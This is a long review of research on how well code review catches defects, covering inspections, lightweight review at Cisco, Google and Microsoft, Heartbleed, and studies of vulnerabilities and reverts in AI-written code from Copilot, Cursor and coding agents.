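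The effect of review speed is hard to isolate in workplace data. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes one organization where programmers reviewed their own code at more than 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then inspected it at a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68% of the remaining defects. The colleagues worked more slowly and were new to the code, and either difference could have helped them find a larger share.

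### Which conditions raise the detection rate

The experiments best support changing how individuals search. Myers's pairs did well by working separately and pooling their results, and the teams that replaced a meeting with more reading also found more defects. Giving readers a specific job seems to help too. In another experiment described in *A Family of Empirical Studies*, 48 graduate students and 21 professionals searched the same two requirements documents for defects. Some read however they liked, some used a checklist, and others followed a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of defect, such as missing functions. Readers who followed a procedure found more of the defects it targeted and just as many of the others. Readers with checklists did no better than those with no instructions, which suggests that a list of possible defects is less useful than a method for finding them.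 These data don't establish that the same procedures work as well on code.

The evidence for reading slowly is correlational, even in Kemerer and Paulk's careful analysis, because the programmers chose their own speeds. The evidence for reviewing code in small pieces is also correlational. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites inspectors who found 72% more errors when modules were smaller, but small modules may differ from large ones in other ways. Researchers could settle much of this by giving people the same code and randomly assigning how long they have to read it.

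Choosing good reviewers probably matters more than any of this, given how widely the Korean teams' results differed. But the experiments mostly identified good reviewers only after they had done the reviews, and none tested whether a manager could pick the best ones in advance. Years in industry would have been a bad guide in the Korean study.

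## Lightweight review and what its comments are about, 2006 to 2018

While researchers were still working out how to run inspection meetings, open-source programmers, who lived far apart and seldom met, were reviewing one another's code without them. Rigby (2014), in *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, found it surprising that most large, successful open-source projects adopted review at all, since companies struggled to schedule inspections and readily skipped them when deadlines were tight.

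### From the meeting to the web page

Until the late 2000s, most of these projects reviewed code by email, as Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues recount in *Modern Code Review* (2018). A programmer posted a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove, to the project's mailing list. Other members asked for changes, and a core developer merged the patch once it was good enough. Some projects let trusted programmers merge first and hear objections afterwards.

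Discussions on a busy mailing list are hard to follow, so programmers moved them into web tools that attach each discussion to the line of code it concerns. Microsoft built CodeFlow, Facebook built Phabricator, and Google engineers wrote Gerrit for open-source projects. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, a programmer copies a project, edits the copy and opens a pull request to propose the changes, which anyone who can see the project can read. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) traced much of the idea behind these tools to an earlier program, ICICLE, which researchers at Bellcore, a telephone research company, built after watching how much time inspections took.

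Reviewers no longer had to be free at the same time. Votta had found that scheduling wasted a fifth of the time between the start and end of an inspection.

When review meetings were dropped, so were the roles of moderator and of the person who read the code aloud. Checklists also fell out of use. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, describe an engineering-software company that still held review meetings and had a 90-item checklist, but some of its employees had never heard of the list. The company also kept no detailed record of what its reviewers found. IBM's moderators had logged every defect with its type and severity, but Microsoft's CodeFlow had no field for this. Microsoft's programmers wanted to get the change fit to merge, and a tally of defects didn't help them do that. Fagan had calculated his detection rates from such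 tallies, so researchers who studied lightweight review had to work from the recorded review conversations instead.

Reviewing every change became practical, and some companies enforced it. Open-source projects were less consistent. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) looked at more than 30 projects that claimed to review their code and found only two that reviewed every change. LibreOffice mostly reviewed newcomers' work. A leading developer of Tycho, a project within the Eclipse family of programming tools, explained that its programmers only had to give others a chance to review a change, usually by posting it and waiting three days.

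### SmartBear's study at Cisco

The largest early study of lightweight review came from SmartBear, a company that sold software for it. In May 2006 SmartBear finished ten months of data collection at Cisco, where 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to a conferencing product before merging it. They carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines of code, using SmartBear's tool, Code Collaborator, which also recorded the measurements. SmartBear's founder, Jason Cohen, told Dr. Dobb's that this was a study of lightweight review "using our tool", and the company later used the study to advertise the tool.

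In an account published by CMCrossroads, SmartBear advises teams to review no more than 200 lines at a time, or 400 at the very most, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes. It bases this advice on a sharp drop in the number of defects found per thousand lines when reviews exceeded 200 lines. Reading speed also seemed to matter. According to the study's book chapter, quoted on Conley's blog, reviews faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases.

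These data only weakly support a limit of 200 lines, though keeping changes small is sensible. One defect is a rate of 50 per thousand lines in a 20-line change but 1 per thousand in a 1,000-line change, so small reviews will supply most of the very high rates even if reviewers are equally good at every size. Large changes may also have been simpler, as at JPL. Cisco's developers didn't follow the advice. Their average review covered 1,280 lines, although a few enormous reviews could account for that.

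The definition of a defect is another problem. Conley reports that SmartBear judged the developers' defect logs unreliable, so it went through a sample of 300 reviews and counted anything that reviewers made the author change. This gave 32 defects per thousand lines, and reviewers found none in 61% of reviews. The count could include a badly named variable, so it may not be comparable to the 38 defects per thousand statements that Aetna's inspectors found in 1975, though the two figures look close. SmartBear concluded that lightweight review is effective, but it didn't run inspections at Cisco for comparison or estimate how many defects the reviewers missed.

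### Google's version

Sadowski and colleagues, most of them Google employees, described code review at Google, which did not sell a review tool at the time. They analysed the logs of about 9 million changes that Google's programmers made between January 2014 and July 2016, interviewed 12 employees and surveyed 44.

| | Median lines changed | Usual number of reviewers | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
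| Lucent inspections, 1994–95 | 263 | 1 to 4 | 10 working days |
| A project at the chip maker AMD | 44 | 2 | 17.5 hours |
| Google | 24 | 1 | under 4 hours |

The Lucent time runs from the request to the last meeting, while the other two end at approval. Reviews for three large Microsoft products took 15 to 20 hours. Google's reviews are faster partly because its changes are so small, with more than a tenth of them altering a single line. Developers typically hear back within an hour on small changes and in about five hours on very large ones. Over 80% of changes need at most one round of corrections.

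Fewer than a quarter of Google's changes had a second reviewer, and most changes got no comment apart from the approval. A reviewer may find nothing to object to in a 24-line change. Programmers spent an average of 3.2 hours a week reviewing, with a median of 2.6 hours. The median reviewer handled about four changes a week, so a typical review may have taken around 40 minutes, though a few large changes probably took up much of the time.

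The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that the aim was to force programmers to write code that others could understand. Review also ensured that more than one person knew each piece of code. Finding bugs was welcome but secondary, the employee said. *Modern code review*, Reid's notes on the Google study, lists the four purposes that current programmers gave. Only one, preventing accidents, is mainly about defects. The others are education, maintaining norms such as a consistent style, and gatekeeping.

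### What reviewers write about

Mäntylä and Lassenius collected issues from code reviews at a company and by students. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at the engineering-software company, whose three products each had more than a million lines of code, and recorded 388 issues. He also analysed 371 issues from 23 reviews in which students checked Java code averaging 188 lines. He sorted the issues by whether they affected what the program did. The researchers called all of them defects, but most concerned maintainability, or how easily people could understand and modify the code.

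About 20% of the issues raised in the company's reviews concerned faulty behaviour, compared with 13% in the students' reviews. After the researchers removed false alarms, maintainability issues made up 77% of the remainder at the company and 85% among the students. Lassenius classified 95 of the issues separately and agreed with Mäntylä on 82% of them, so the result doesn't depend much on one person's judgement.

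At the company, 55% of the maintainability issues concerned the structure of the code, such as a function in the wrong place or a simpler way to do the same job. A third concerned names, comments and other documentation, and only a tenth concerned spacing and indentation. Structural problems can slow down later work. In one experiment that Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, programmers worked on two systems that did the same thing, and those with the worse-structured one took 28% longer to add features and 36% longer to fix errors.

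People can ignore a comment, so Beller and colleagues classified the changes that authors made during review. They used the two projects that reviewed everything: ConQAT, which produces reports on software quality, and GROMACS, which simulates molecules. In three samples totaling 1,469 changes, 69% to 81% of the changes concerned maintainability, depending on the sample. Reviewers' comments had prompted 78% to 90% of the changes. At least in ConQAT, authors made nearly all the others on their own initiative, and only when the reviewer had also asked for something.

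Bacchelli and Bird studied whether programmers got what they wanted from review. They surveyed 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft, of whom 44% gave finding defects as their first reason for reviewing code and 39% gave improving the code. They also sorted 570 comments from 200 discussions in CodeFlow. Only 14% were about defects, compared with 29% about improving the code. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 dealt with small logic errors such as a wrong condition, 6 with larger design problems and 5 with security.

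The 14% isn't directly comparable with the one in four from the earlier studies. Bacchelli and Bird counted every message in a discussion, including questions, answers and social remarks. Among only the comments on defects and code improvements, defects make up 32%. The researchers also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which leaves out any defect that a reviewer pointed out in one comment and the author fixed without replying.

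Two years later, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015) reported in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, also from Microsoft, that about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect and at least half concern maintainability. The paper is a short summary of a conference talk, and they didn't say how many comments they had examined or how they had classified them.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Number | About defects | About maintainability |
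|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, company | Issues raised in meetings | 388 | about 20% | over 70% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius, students | Issues raised in meetings | 371 | 13% | over 70% |
| Beller and colleagues | Changes made during review | 1,469 | 19–31% | 69–81% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | All messages in discussions | 570 | 14% | 29% |
| Czerwonka and colleagues | Reviewers' comments | not given | about 15% | at least 50% |

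The share of comments that point out defects depends more on what happens before review. The company's programmers had tried out their code and the students had tested theirs, which removed many defects before a reviewer could comment on them. Dropping the inspection meeting probably didn't cause this mix, because Lucent's inspectors held meetings and only 18% of the issues they recorded were defects.

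Tools can also take over some of the other comments. In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) sorted the problems reviewers raised in seven open-source projects into 116 types and judged that tools could accurately detect 38% of them. Google already had 110 automatic analysers posting comments next to the human ones. If a team installs such tools and its reviewers stop mentioning spacing, the share of their comments that concern defects will rise even if they find no more defects.

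Many Microsoft programmers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of reviewing was understanding the change, which would explain why so few comments dealt with deep problems. Survey respondents said that finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and some programmers admitted that in unfamiliar code they looked only for obvious mistakes. Czerwonka and colleagues found that authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful the first time that person reviewed a part of the code, but about 67% by the third time. Who took part also mattered in the Lucent experiment. At ConQAT, by contrast, Beller and colleagues found that the choice of reviewer had no significant effect on how many changes followed, perhaps because some of the developers had worked together for over eight years. But they counted changes of every kind, so one reviewer could still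 have been much better than another at spotting defects.

### Why a share of comments isn't a detection rate

The 15% is a share of the comments, not of the defects in the code, so it doesn't show that reviewers miss most defects or that a team could do without human reviewers. The title *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* encourages these conclusions, but the text says only that reviews "often" don't find defects serious enough to block a change.

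Suppose two teams review code that contains ten defects.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 10 | 10 |
| Comments that each report a different defect | 9 | 3 |
| Other comments | 51 | 17 |
| Share of comments about defects | 15% | 15% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% |

Both teams match Microsoft's figure, but Team A misses one defect and Team B misses seven. Nobody can tell the teams apart without knowing how many defects the code contained, and none of the five samples includes that number.

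Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, a blogger's reply to the Microsoft talk, makes the same objection with an analogy. Only about 15% of smokers get lung cancer, but smoking causes more than 80% of lung cancers. The blogger adds that if reviews averaged four comments each, more than half would include one about a defect. If each comment independently has a 15% chance of being about a defect, the share is slightly lower, at 48% (1 − 0.85⁴). It would be lower still if comments about defects tended to cluster in the same reviews.

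The blogger also claims that review finds an extra 60% of defects. That figure comes from a 2003 book, which predates the practice that Czerwonka and colleagues were criticizing, so it can't show how well that practice works. Lightweight review may well catch a smaller share of defects than inspection did, but the comment studies can't show that.

Google's survey gets a little closer, because it asked about specific changes. Of the 44 programmers, each of whom had recently had a change reviewed, two said that the comments had found a bug. Even that small proportion would amount to roughly 900 changes a day, because Google's programmers merge about 20,000 each working day. With so few responses, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 15%. And if most 24-line changes contain no defect, even a perfect reviewer would rarely find one.

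The best evidence against lightweight review in these studies is the kind of defect reviewers reported and what they said about their own work. One senior developer at Microsoft had often seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems. This suggests that reviewers miss serious defects but does not show how many. The 65 logic slips out of 78 are harder to interpret, since small slips may be more common than design errors.

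Review can also prevent defects without anyone writing a comment, because authors who expect a reader may take more care. One Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to colleagues "drives a higher standard of coding", and thought this mattered more than the result of the review. At Cisco, authors added explanatory notes for their reviewers in about 15% of reviews, and the reviewers then found almost no defects. CMCrossroads gives two possible reasons, that the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes or that the notes had made the reviewers less alert. SmartBear read a sample of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the code. This shows that the reviewers were paying attention, but not that the authors had fixed anything, since the programmers who wrote notes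 may have been more careful to begin with.

If authors do take more care, even a detection rate would understate the benefit of review. Suppose a programmer would submit ten defects if nobody were going to read the code, but fixes four of them first when expecting a reviewer. A reviewer who catches three of the remaining six has a detection rate of 50%, but review has kept out seven of the ten. Authors could also take less care because they expect somebody else to check. To find out, researchers would have to tell some authors, chosen at random, that nobody was going to read their code, and then count the defects in what they submitted.

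## Defects that pass human review, 2013 to 2024

Software projects don't withhold review from randomly chosen changes, so researchers have looked for the effect of review in project histories. They check whether the more thoroughly reviewed parts of a program later had fewer escaped defects.

### Review coverage and later defects

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, compared components (directories of source files) within three open-source projects, Qt (a toolkit for building applications), VTK (which draws 3D graphics) and ITK (which analyses images). For each component, they calculated the share of merged changes that had a recorded review and counted the defects that programmers fixed in the six months after a release. They dropped two other projects because they could link only 2% of Android's changes and 14% of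 LibreOffice's to a review.

In Qt 5.0.0, 87% of the components with a later defect had full review coverage. That sounds damning, but so did 90% of all the components. The paper's counts allow a fairer comparison:

| Release | Fully reviewed components with a later defect | Other components with a later defect |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
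| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The researchers tested whether fully reviewed components had fewer defects and found a statistically significant difference only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK, the fully reviewed components had more defects.

McIntosh and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for other differences between components, such as size, past defects and the number of people who had worked on them. After this adjustment, higher review coverage was associated with fewer defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but there was no significant association in ITK or in Qt 5.1.0, where the gap before adjustment had been widest.

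For a typical Qt 5.0.0 component, the model predicted at least one later defect if coverage was below 60%, and at least two if it was below 6%. These figures may overstate the effect, because the researchers rounded every positive prediction up to the next whole number, so 0.1 defects became one. Some of the worst components also belonged to one part of Qt, QtSerialPort, where coverage never exceeded 10%. Programmers had built much of it in an experimental area with lax review rules, and experimental code may have more defects for reasons unrelated to review.

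Coverage also counts a change as reviewed if its own author was the only person to approve it. The researchers therefore examined how much reviewing had taken place in the fully reviewed components. VTK had too few such components to analyse. In the other three releases, components where more changes were approved without comment had more later defects. In Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted five additional defects once authors had approved 84% of a component's changes themselves. A 2016 extension, *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, also linked later defects to how well the reviewers knew the code.

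In three other open-source systems, unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce a defect as reviewed ones. But when researchers repeated the analysis of review coverage and participation at Sony Mobile, they found no relationship between either one and defects.

### The replication on Qt and Chrome

Krutauz, Dey, Rigby and Mockus reran the Qt analysis for *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, using data from McIntosh, and added six releases of Google's Chrome browser. They could not confirm that the review measures helped explain later defects. The model fitted the data almost as well without any of these measures.

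Individual review measures also predicted defects inconsistently. Hasty review (approval at more than 200 lines an hour) was one of the strongest predictors in Qt 5.1 but had little influence in Chrome. The length of discussion mattered in both Qt releases but not in Chrome. Many of the measures are correlated, so researchers have to leave some out, and the results depended heavily on which ones. Past defects and the number of people who had worked on the code were better predictors overall. McIntosh told the team that he had never thought review measures could outweigh the traditional ones.

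Krutauz and colleagues then used a Bayesian network, a model that maps how the measures depend on one another. In the combined data, only three measures were directly linked to later defects: past defects, the component's size, and the number of people who had each contributed less than 5% of its changes. Review measures were linked to later defects only through these three.

This seriously weakens the claim that low review coverage or silent approvals cause a particular number of extra defects. It is much weaker evidence against review itself, because Chrome requires a review of every change and its data can therefore only compare more reviewing with less.

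### Why risky code confuses the comparison

In Chrome 39, directories with fewer than 10 reviews had an 18% chance of a later defect, compared with 70% for those with 36 or more. Each change to a directory brings another review and another chance of a mistake, so reviews and defects rise together without the reviews causing the defects. Teams may also ask more people to look at code that has caused trouble before.

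Suppose programmers put 20 defects into a difficult component and 5 into an easy one. Careful reviewers catch 60% of the defects in the difficult component, so 8 escape. Someone skims the easy component and catches 20%, so 4 escape. The carefully reviewed component ends up with twice as many escaped defects, even though its reviewers caught three times the share of defects.

Researchers try to correct for this by comparing components of similar size and with similar histories. That works only if the measurements capture what made the code risky, and a line count is a poor measure of how difficult code is. The adjustment can also hide a real benefit of careful review. A component that has had careless reviewers for years has probably accumulated many defects, so a model that adjusts for past defects removes some of the harm done by careless reviewing from its estimate.

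### Reviews that missed defects at Mozilla

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) examined individual changes that Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, merged during 2013. It used the SZZ algorithm to trace later repairs back to the changes that had last touched the same lines. Of 28,127 reviews, 15,188 (54%) had approved a change that SZZ identified as faulty. The share was almost the same in the three largest modules.

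The true figure is probably lower. Mozilla's tracking system holds feature requests as well as defect reports, and the researchers treated every change as a repair. If a programmer rewrote a working line to add a requested feature, SZZ could mark the original change as faulty. The researchers checked 429 of SZZ's suggestions by hand, but the 9% they rejected were only those that involved nothing more than formatting, comments or blank lines. Earlier studies of Mozilla had put the share of faulty changes at 30% and 42%. However, the researchers looked for repairs only until mid-2014, so they missed defects that surfaced later.

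The 54% is the share of reviews that missed at least one defect, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show what share of defects reviewers missed. If every change started with one defect, reviewers would have caught 46% of them. If every change started with three, reviewers could have caught 77% of them and still missed at least one in 54% of changes (1 − 0.77³ ≈ 0.54). If 54% of the changes had a defect and the rest had none, reviewers might have caught nothing.

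The study's findings about the circumstances in which reviewers miss defects are more useful. The effects below are calculated from the coefficients for Mozilla as a whole, assuming natural logarithms.

| Difference between two reviews | Change in the chance of a miss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 changed lines instead of 10 | +23 |
| 10 requests in the reviewer's queue instead of none | +4 |
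| 1,000 past reviews by the reviewer instead of 10 | −6 |
| 5 people in the discussion instead of 2 | −9 |
| An additional "super review" | −14 |

The size of a change had by far the largest effect, but a longer change also gives its author more chances to make a mistake, so some of the 23 points would remain even if reviewers read long and short changes equally well. A reviewer's workload had a small effect in every module. Reviews with more comments from the reviewer were slightly more likely to have missed a defect, perhaps because reviewers comment more on changes that have more problems.

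Mozilla requires a super review, an extra check by one of about 30 senior programmers, when a change affects its core infrastructure. Such changes ought to be riskier than average, yet they were less often faulty. The people who write them may also be more skilled, which the study's measures of experience would only partly capture. The best of Kononenko and colleagues' models accounted for only 17% of the variation.

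### Experiments with security flaws

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing code whose defects they already know. Several have done this with vulnerabilities, which are defects that an attacker can exploit. Vulnerabilities are hard for reviewers to find because the program usually works correctly until someone sends it input its author didn't expect.

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 reviewers to search a web application with known flaws. None found every flaw. The researchers concluded that finding a vulnerability can take several people, which makes manual review expensive.

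In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz and colleagues asked 146 developers to review a change that used input without properly checking it. They then told those who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability and let them try again. Over the two attempts, 86 developers (59%) found it. Many of them needed the warning, so fewer than 59% found the flaw in the ordinary review, even though the researchers considered it well known and easy to detect. Developers did better when the code made the possible attack visible.

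The warning may have helped less than it appears. Everyone who received it also looked at the code a second time, and the experiments on inspection meetings found that second readings catch more defects even without a warning.

The team's next experiment, *Less is More* (2022), avoided this by comparing different groups of developers, 150 people in all. Reviewers told to concentrate on security were more likely to find the vulnerabilities. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Checklists had also failed to help in the earlier experiment on requirements documents. Braz and Bacchelli's later *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) attributes part of the effect to the reviewer's mental attitude.

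The 2022 result is useful to teams concerned about security because a one-line instruction takes almost no effort to add. It also suggests that many reviewers could have recognized these flaws but weren't looking for them. However, an instruction that works in a single experimental session may become less effective when a reviewer sees it on every change for a year.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, submitted code for a new feature called heartbeat, which lets two computers check that their connection is still open. One computer sends a short piece of text along with its length, and the other sends the text back.

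OpenSSL didn't check whether a message was as long as its sender claimed. If an attacker sent the four letters "bird" and claimed to have sent 500, the server copied 500 characters from its memory, starting at "bird", and returned them. The other 496 were whatever was stored next to it. An attacker could claim up to 65,535 characters and repeat the request. *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explains that the stolen memory could include passwords and the server's private encryption keys.

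The repair took only a few lines. A heartbeat message has 1 byte for its type, 2 for the stated length, the text itself, and at least 16 bytes of padding. The server now ignores any message that fails this test:

1 + 2 + stated length + 16 ≤ bytes actually received

A valid message containing "bird" needs 23 bytes, and the server receives 23. The attacker's version would need 519 bytes, but the server still receives only 23, so it discards the message.

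Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed Seggelmann's code and merged it at about 11 p.m. GMT on 31 December 2011 (Henson, 2011). The change lists Seggelmann as the submitter and "steve" as the only reviewer, so it would count as reviewed in a study of review coverage. Seggelmann later said that he had forgotten to validate a length variable and that the reviewer apparently hadn't noticed either.

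To catch the defect, Henson would have had to realize that the length came from the other computer and could be false. He would have had to remember this until he reached the line that copies the text, and then notice that nothing in between had compared the stated length with the size of the message. Each line in the change did what it appeared to do. The defect was the missing check, and a review tool highlights only lines that are present.

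Seggelmann almost certainly knew the rule. He was the first author of the heartbeat standard, *RFC 6520* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), which appeared two months after the merge and requires computers to discard such messages. Henson would not have needed a reminder that security matters in an encryption library, either, so a general instruction to think about security might have helped less here than it helped Braz's participants. An instruction to "find every length that comes from outside and check what limits it" would have been more useful.

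OpenSSL released the code containing the Heartbleed bug in March 2012. In *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, Wheeler (2014) explains why other checks also missed the bug. Most test suites check that correct input produces correct output, and they seldom include a message whose stated length is wrong. Tools that measure how much of the code the tests run can't detect missing code. Fuzzers, which feed a program random input, usually look for crashes, and reading too much memory rarely causes one. Most tools that scan source code for vulnerabilities couldn't analyze OpenSSL's convoluted code.

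Neel Mehta and his team at Google found the Heartbleed defect on 21 March 2014 by reviewing the source code, about 27 months after the code was merged. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April with an improved fuzzer. By then it affected roughly half a million of the web's secure servers. Attackers used it to get into Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, and took data on 4.5 million patients.

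One expert reader missed the Heartbleed defect, and another group of readers later found it. Nobody knows how many other people read the code in between, so we can't use Heartbleed to calculate how often reviewers detect defects, but it supports using different kinds of checks together. In 2015 Hanno Boeck combined a newer fuzzer with a tool that detects improper memory access, and the two tools found Heartbleed automatically in six hours.

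### How many defects human reviewers catch

The project histories don't show what share of defects reviewers caught, so the most usable figures come from studies in which people searched for defects the researchers already knew about. Inspection records and programmers' logs of their own defects supplement these figures.

| Kind of defect | Share found | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
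| Faulty behaviour in a small program | 46% and 57% on average | Pairs inspecting Pascal programs, and students reading railway signalling code alone |
| Mixed defects in formal inspections | 57% on average | The literature review that El-Emam and Laitenberger cite |
| Design defects | Nearly two thirds | Programmers reviewing their own designs at the recommended speed |
| Input that the code fails to check | Below 59% unprompted | The 146 developers in the 2021 experiment |
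| Mismatches between components | No reliable rate | Readers did well on small programs, but inspectors in industry apparently did badly |
| Code that is hard to maintain | No rate | Nobody has a complete list of such problems to compare with |

Careful reviewers can reasonably be expected to find about half to two thirds of the faulty behaviour that is recognizable from the code under review. Individual results vary widely, and the well-known rates above 80%, from Aetna and Jones, are poor guides to what a single review will find.

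Everyday review probably catches less than this. The participants in the experiments had set aside time to read and knew that researchers would examine the results, which may not be true of a colleague approving a pull request between other tasks. Small changes help because there is less to read, but they also show the reviewer less of the surrounding program. A team shouldn't count on a single unprompted reviewer to catch a missing check like the one in Heartbleed much more than half the time.

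## Defects in AI-written code, 2021 to 2026

The detection rates measured so far come from code that people wrote. If an AI system writes the code, more defects could escape review, either because the code contains more of them or because reviewers find them harder to spot.

The first studies looked for security flaws in code from GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. One team gave Copilot 89 tasks built around the most dangerous kinds of vulnerability, and about 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026). Another team found weaknesses in 29.5% of the Python snippets and 24.2% of the JavaScript snippets that Copilot had generated in public projects. In a third study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to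 believe their code was secure.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that studies testing AI systems on set tasks typically have no matching human code for comparison. The 40% rate came from 89 tasks chosen for being dangerous, and human programmers might also have made many mistakes on them.

### Cursor in open-source projects

Newer tools can edit dozens of files at once, run the program and correct their own errors. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to open-source projects that adopted one such tool, the code editor Cursor. Cursor users can store instructions for the AI in a file inside the project, so the researchers dated adoption from the file's first appearance. They matched 806 projects with this file, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that showed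 no sign of using it.

They then compared how the two groups changed over time. If warnings rose by 50 in a project with Cursor and by 20 in similar projects without it, this method attributes the extra 30 to Cursor. It accounts for differences that existed from the start and trends that affected both groups. It can't account for other changes that coincided with a project's adoption of Cursor, such as a decision to rebuild the product.

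In the first month, projects with Cursor added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain had disappeared after two months. The effects on code quality lasted longer. SonarQube, a tool that scans code for suspicious patterns, produced 30% more warnings, and its measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 42% (25% in the paper's discussion section). Both increases were larger in projects where the people using Cursor did most of the work.

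Not every warning is a defect, and most of the extra warnings came from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings, although complexity was still 9% higher.

Even if code quality stays the same, reviewers miss more defects when a team merges more code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a month containing 20 defects, and its reviewers catch 60% of them and miss 8. If the team merges 4,000 lines of the same quality, there are 80 defects, and reviewers miss 32 at the same detection rate. If they skim to keep up and catch only 30%, they miss 56.

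Many of these projects may have had little review. The median project had three contributors and had received 18 pull requests in total. A company that requires review and testing might have stopped more of the problems before they accumulated.

### Five coding agents compared with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests (PRs) from humans with PRs from five coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run tests and submit changes with little human direction. It covered 33,596 agent PRs and 4,027 human PRs from December 2024 to July 2025, all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (user bookmarks that roughly indicate popularity).

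To look for security weaknesses, Kraishan searched the added lines of 8,933 PRs for text patterns associated with eight classes of vulnerability.

| Pattern in the added code | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the eight classes | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| A password or key written into the code | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Running a piece of text as if it were code | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The differences in all three rows are statistically significant. None of the eight classes was significantly more common in the agents' combined code. Weak encryption and cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser, appeared more often in that code, but the counts were small.

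Only 1.6% of Cursor's PRs and 2.5% of those from OpenAI's Codex contained any of the patterns, compared with 9.5% from Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Code was also more than six times as likely as Codex or Cursor to leave a password or key in the code. But its 9.5% comes from only about 23 PRs, and its changes were much longer than the others, which left more room for errors. Per line, all five agents were close to the human level.

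Kraishan also checked whether teams later undid the changes they had merged.

| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Humans | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot's agent | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from the human rate. Codex's apparent twofold advantage may reflect easier jobs, since people chose which ones to give it. The human and agent PRs are also less closely matched than they appear. The human PRs came from 810 projects where agents were also active, but those projects supplied only 9,750 of the agent PRs. The revert figures include 17,756 PRs from Codex alone, so many of those must come from other projects with different habits.

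The revert count is also rough. For each PR, Kraishan took the file it had changed most and searched the messages on later changes to that file for mentions of a revert. Some of those reverts may have undone someone else's work, and the count misses faulty code that was rewritten without any mention of a revert.

The security patterns have a similar weakness, since they can flag harmless code and they miss any flaw that depends on context. Heartbleed was a missing check, so searching the added lines for suspicious text would not have found it. The result is good evidence that these agents didn't add many crude security mistakes to popular projects, but it doesn't rule out subtler ones.

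### Why other studies report many more flaws

Companies that sell tools for checking AI code have reported much worse results. In December 2025 CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, announced that AI-written code has about 1.7 times as many issues as human code, according to a headline listed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a finding that 45% of code samples from AI models failed security tests. It also cites a study that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-written files on GitHub.

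These figures can all be correct, because they measure different things. The choice of tasks matters most. If a researcher asks only for code where a security mistake is likely, the failure rate will be high, but most PRs don't involve such code. If 5% of ordinary PRs did, and agents got 40% of those wrong, 2% of all PRs would have a flaw, which is close to what Kraishan found.

The ratio of mistakes in AI code to mistakes in human code also depends on whether they are counted per line or per pull request (PR). Suppose people and agents both make one security mistake per 2,000 lines, but the average human PR has 50 lines and the average agent PR has 500. Agents then make ten times as many mistakes per PR. An "issue" can also be anything the tool comments on, including a poorly chosen name.

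Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, examined more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java written by people and by three AI models. The AI code was simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more high-risk vulnerabilities. These findings don't necessarily agree with Kraishan's. The study examined model output, whereas Kraishan examined changes that someone had thought worth submitting to a real project. Before submission, an agent may have run the tests and fixed its errors, or its user may have thrown away the worst attempts. *Between the Commits* (2026) notes that studies of finished code can't detect errors corrected along the way.

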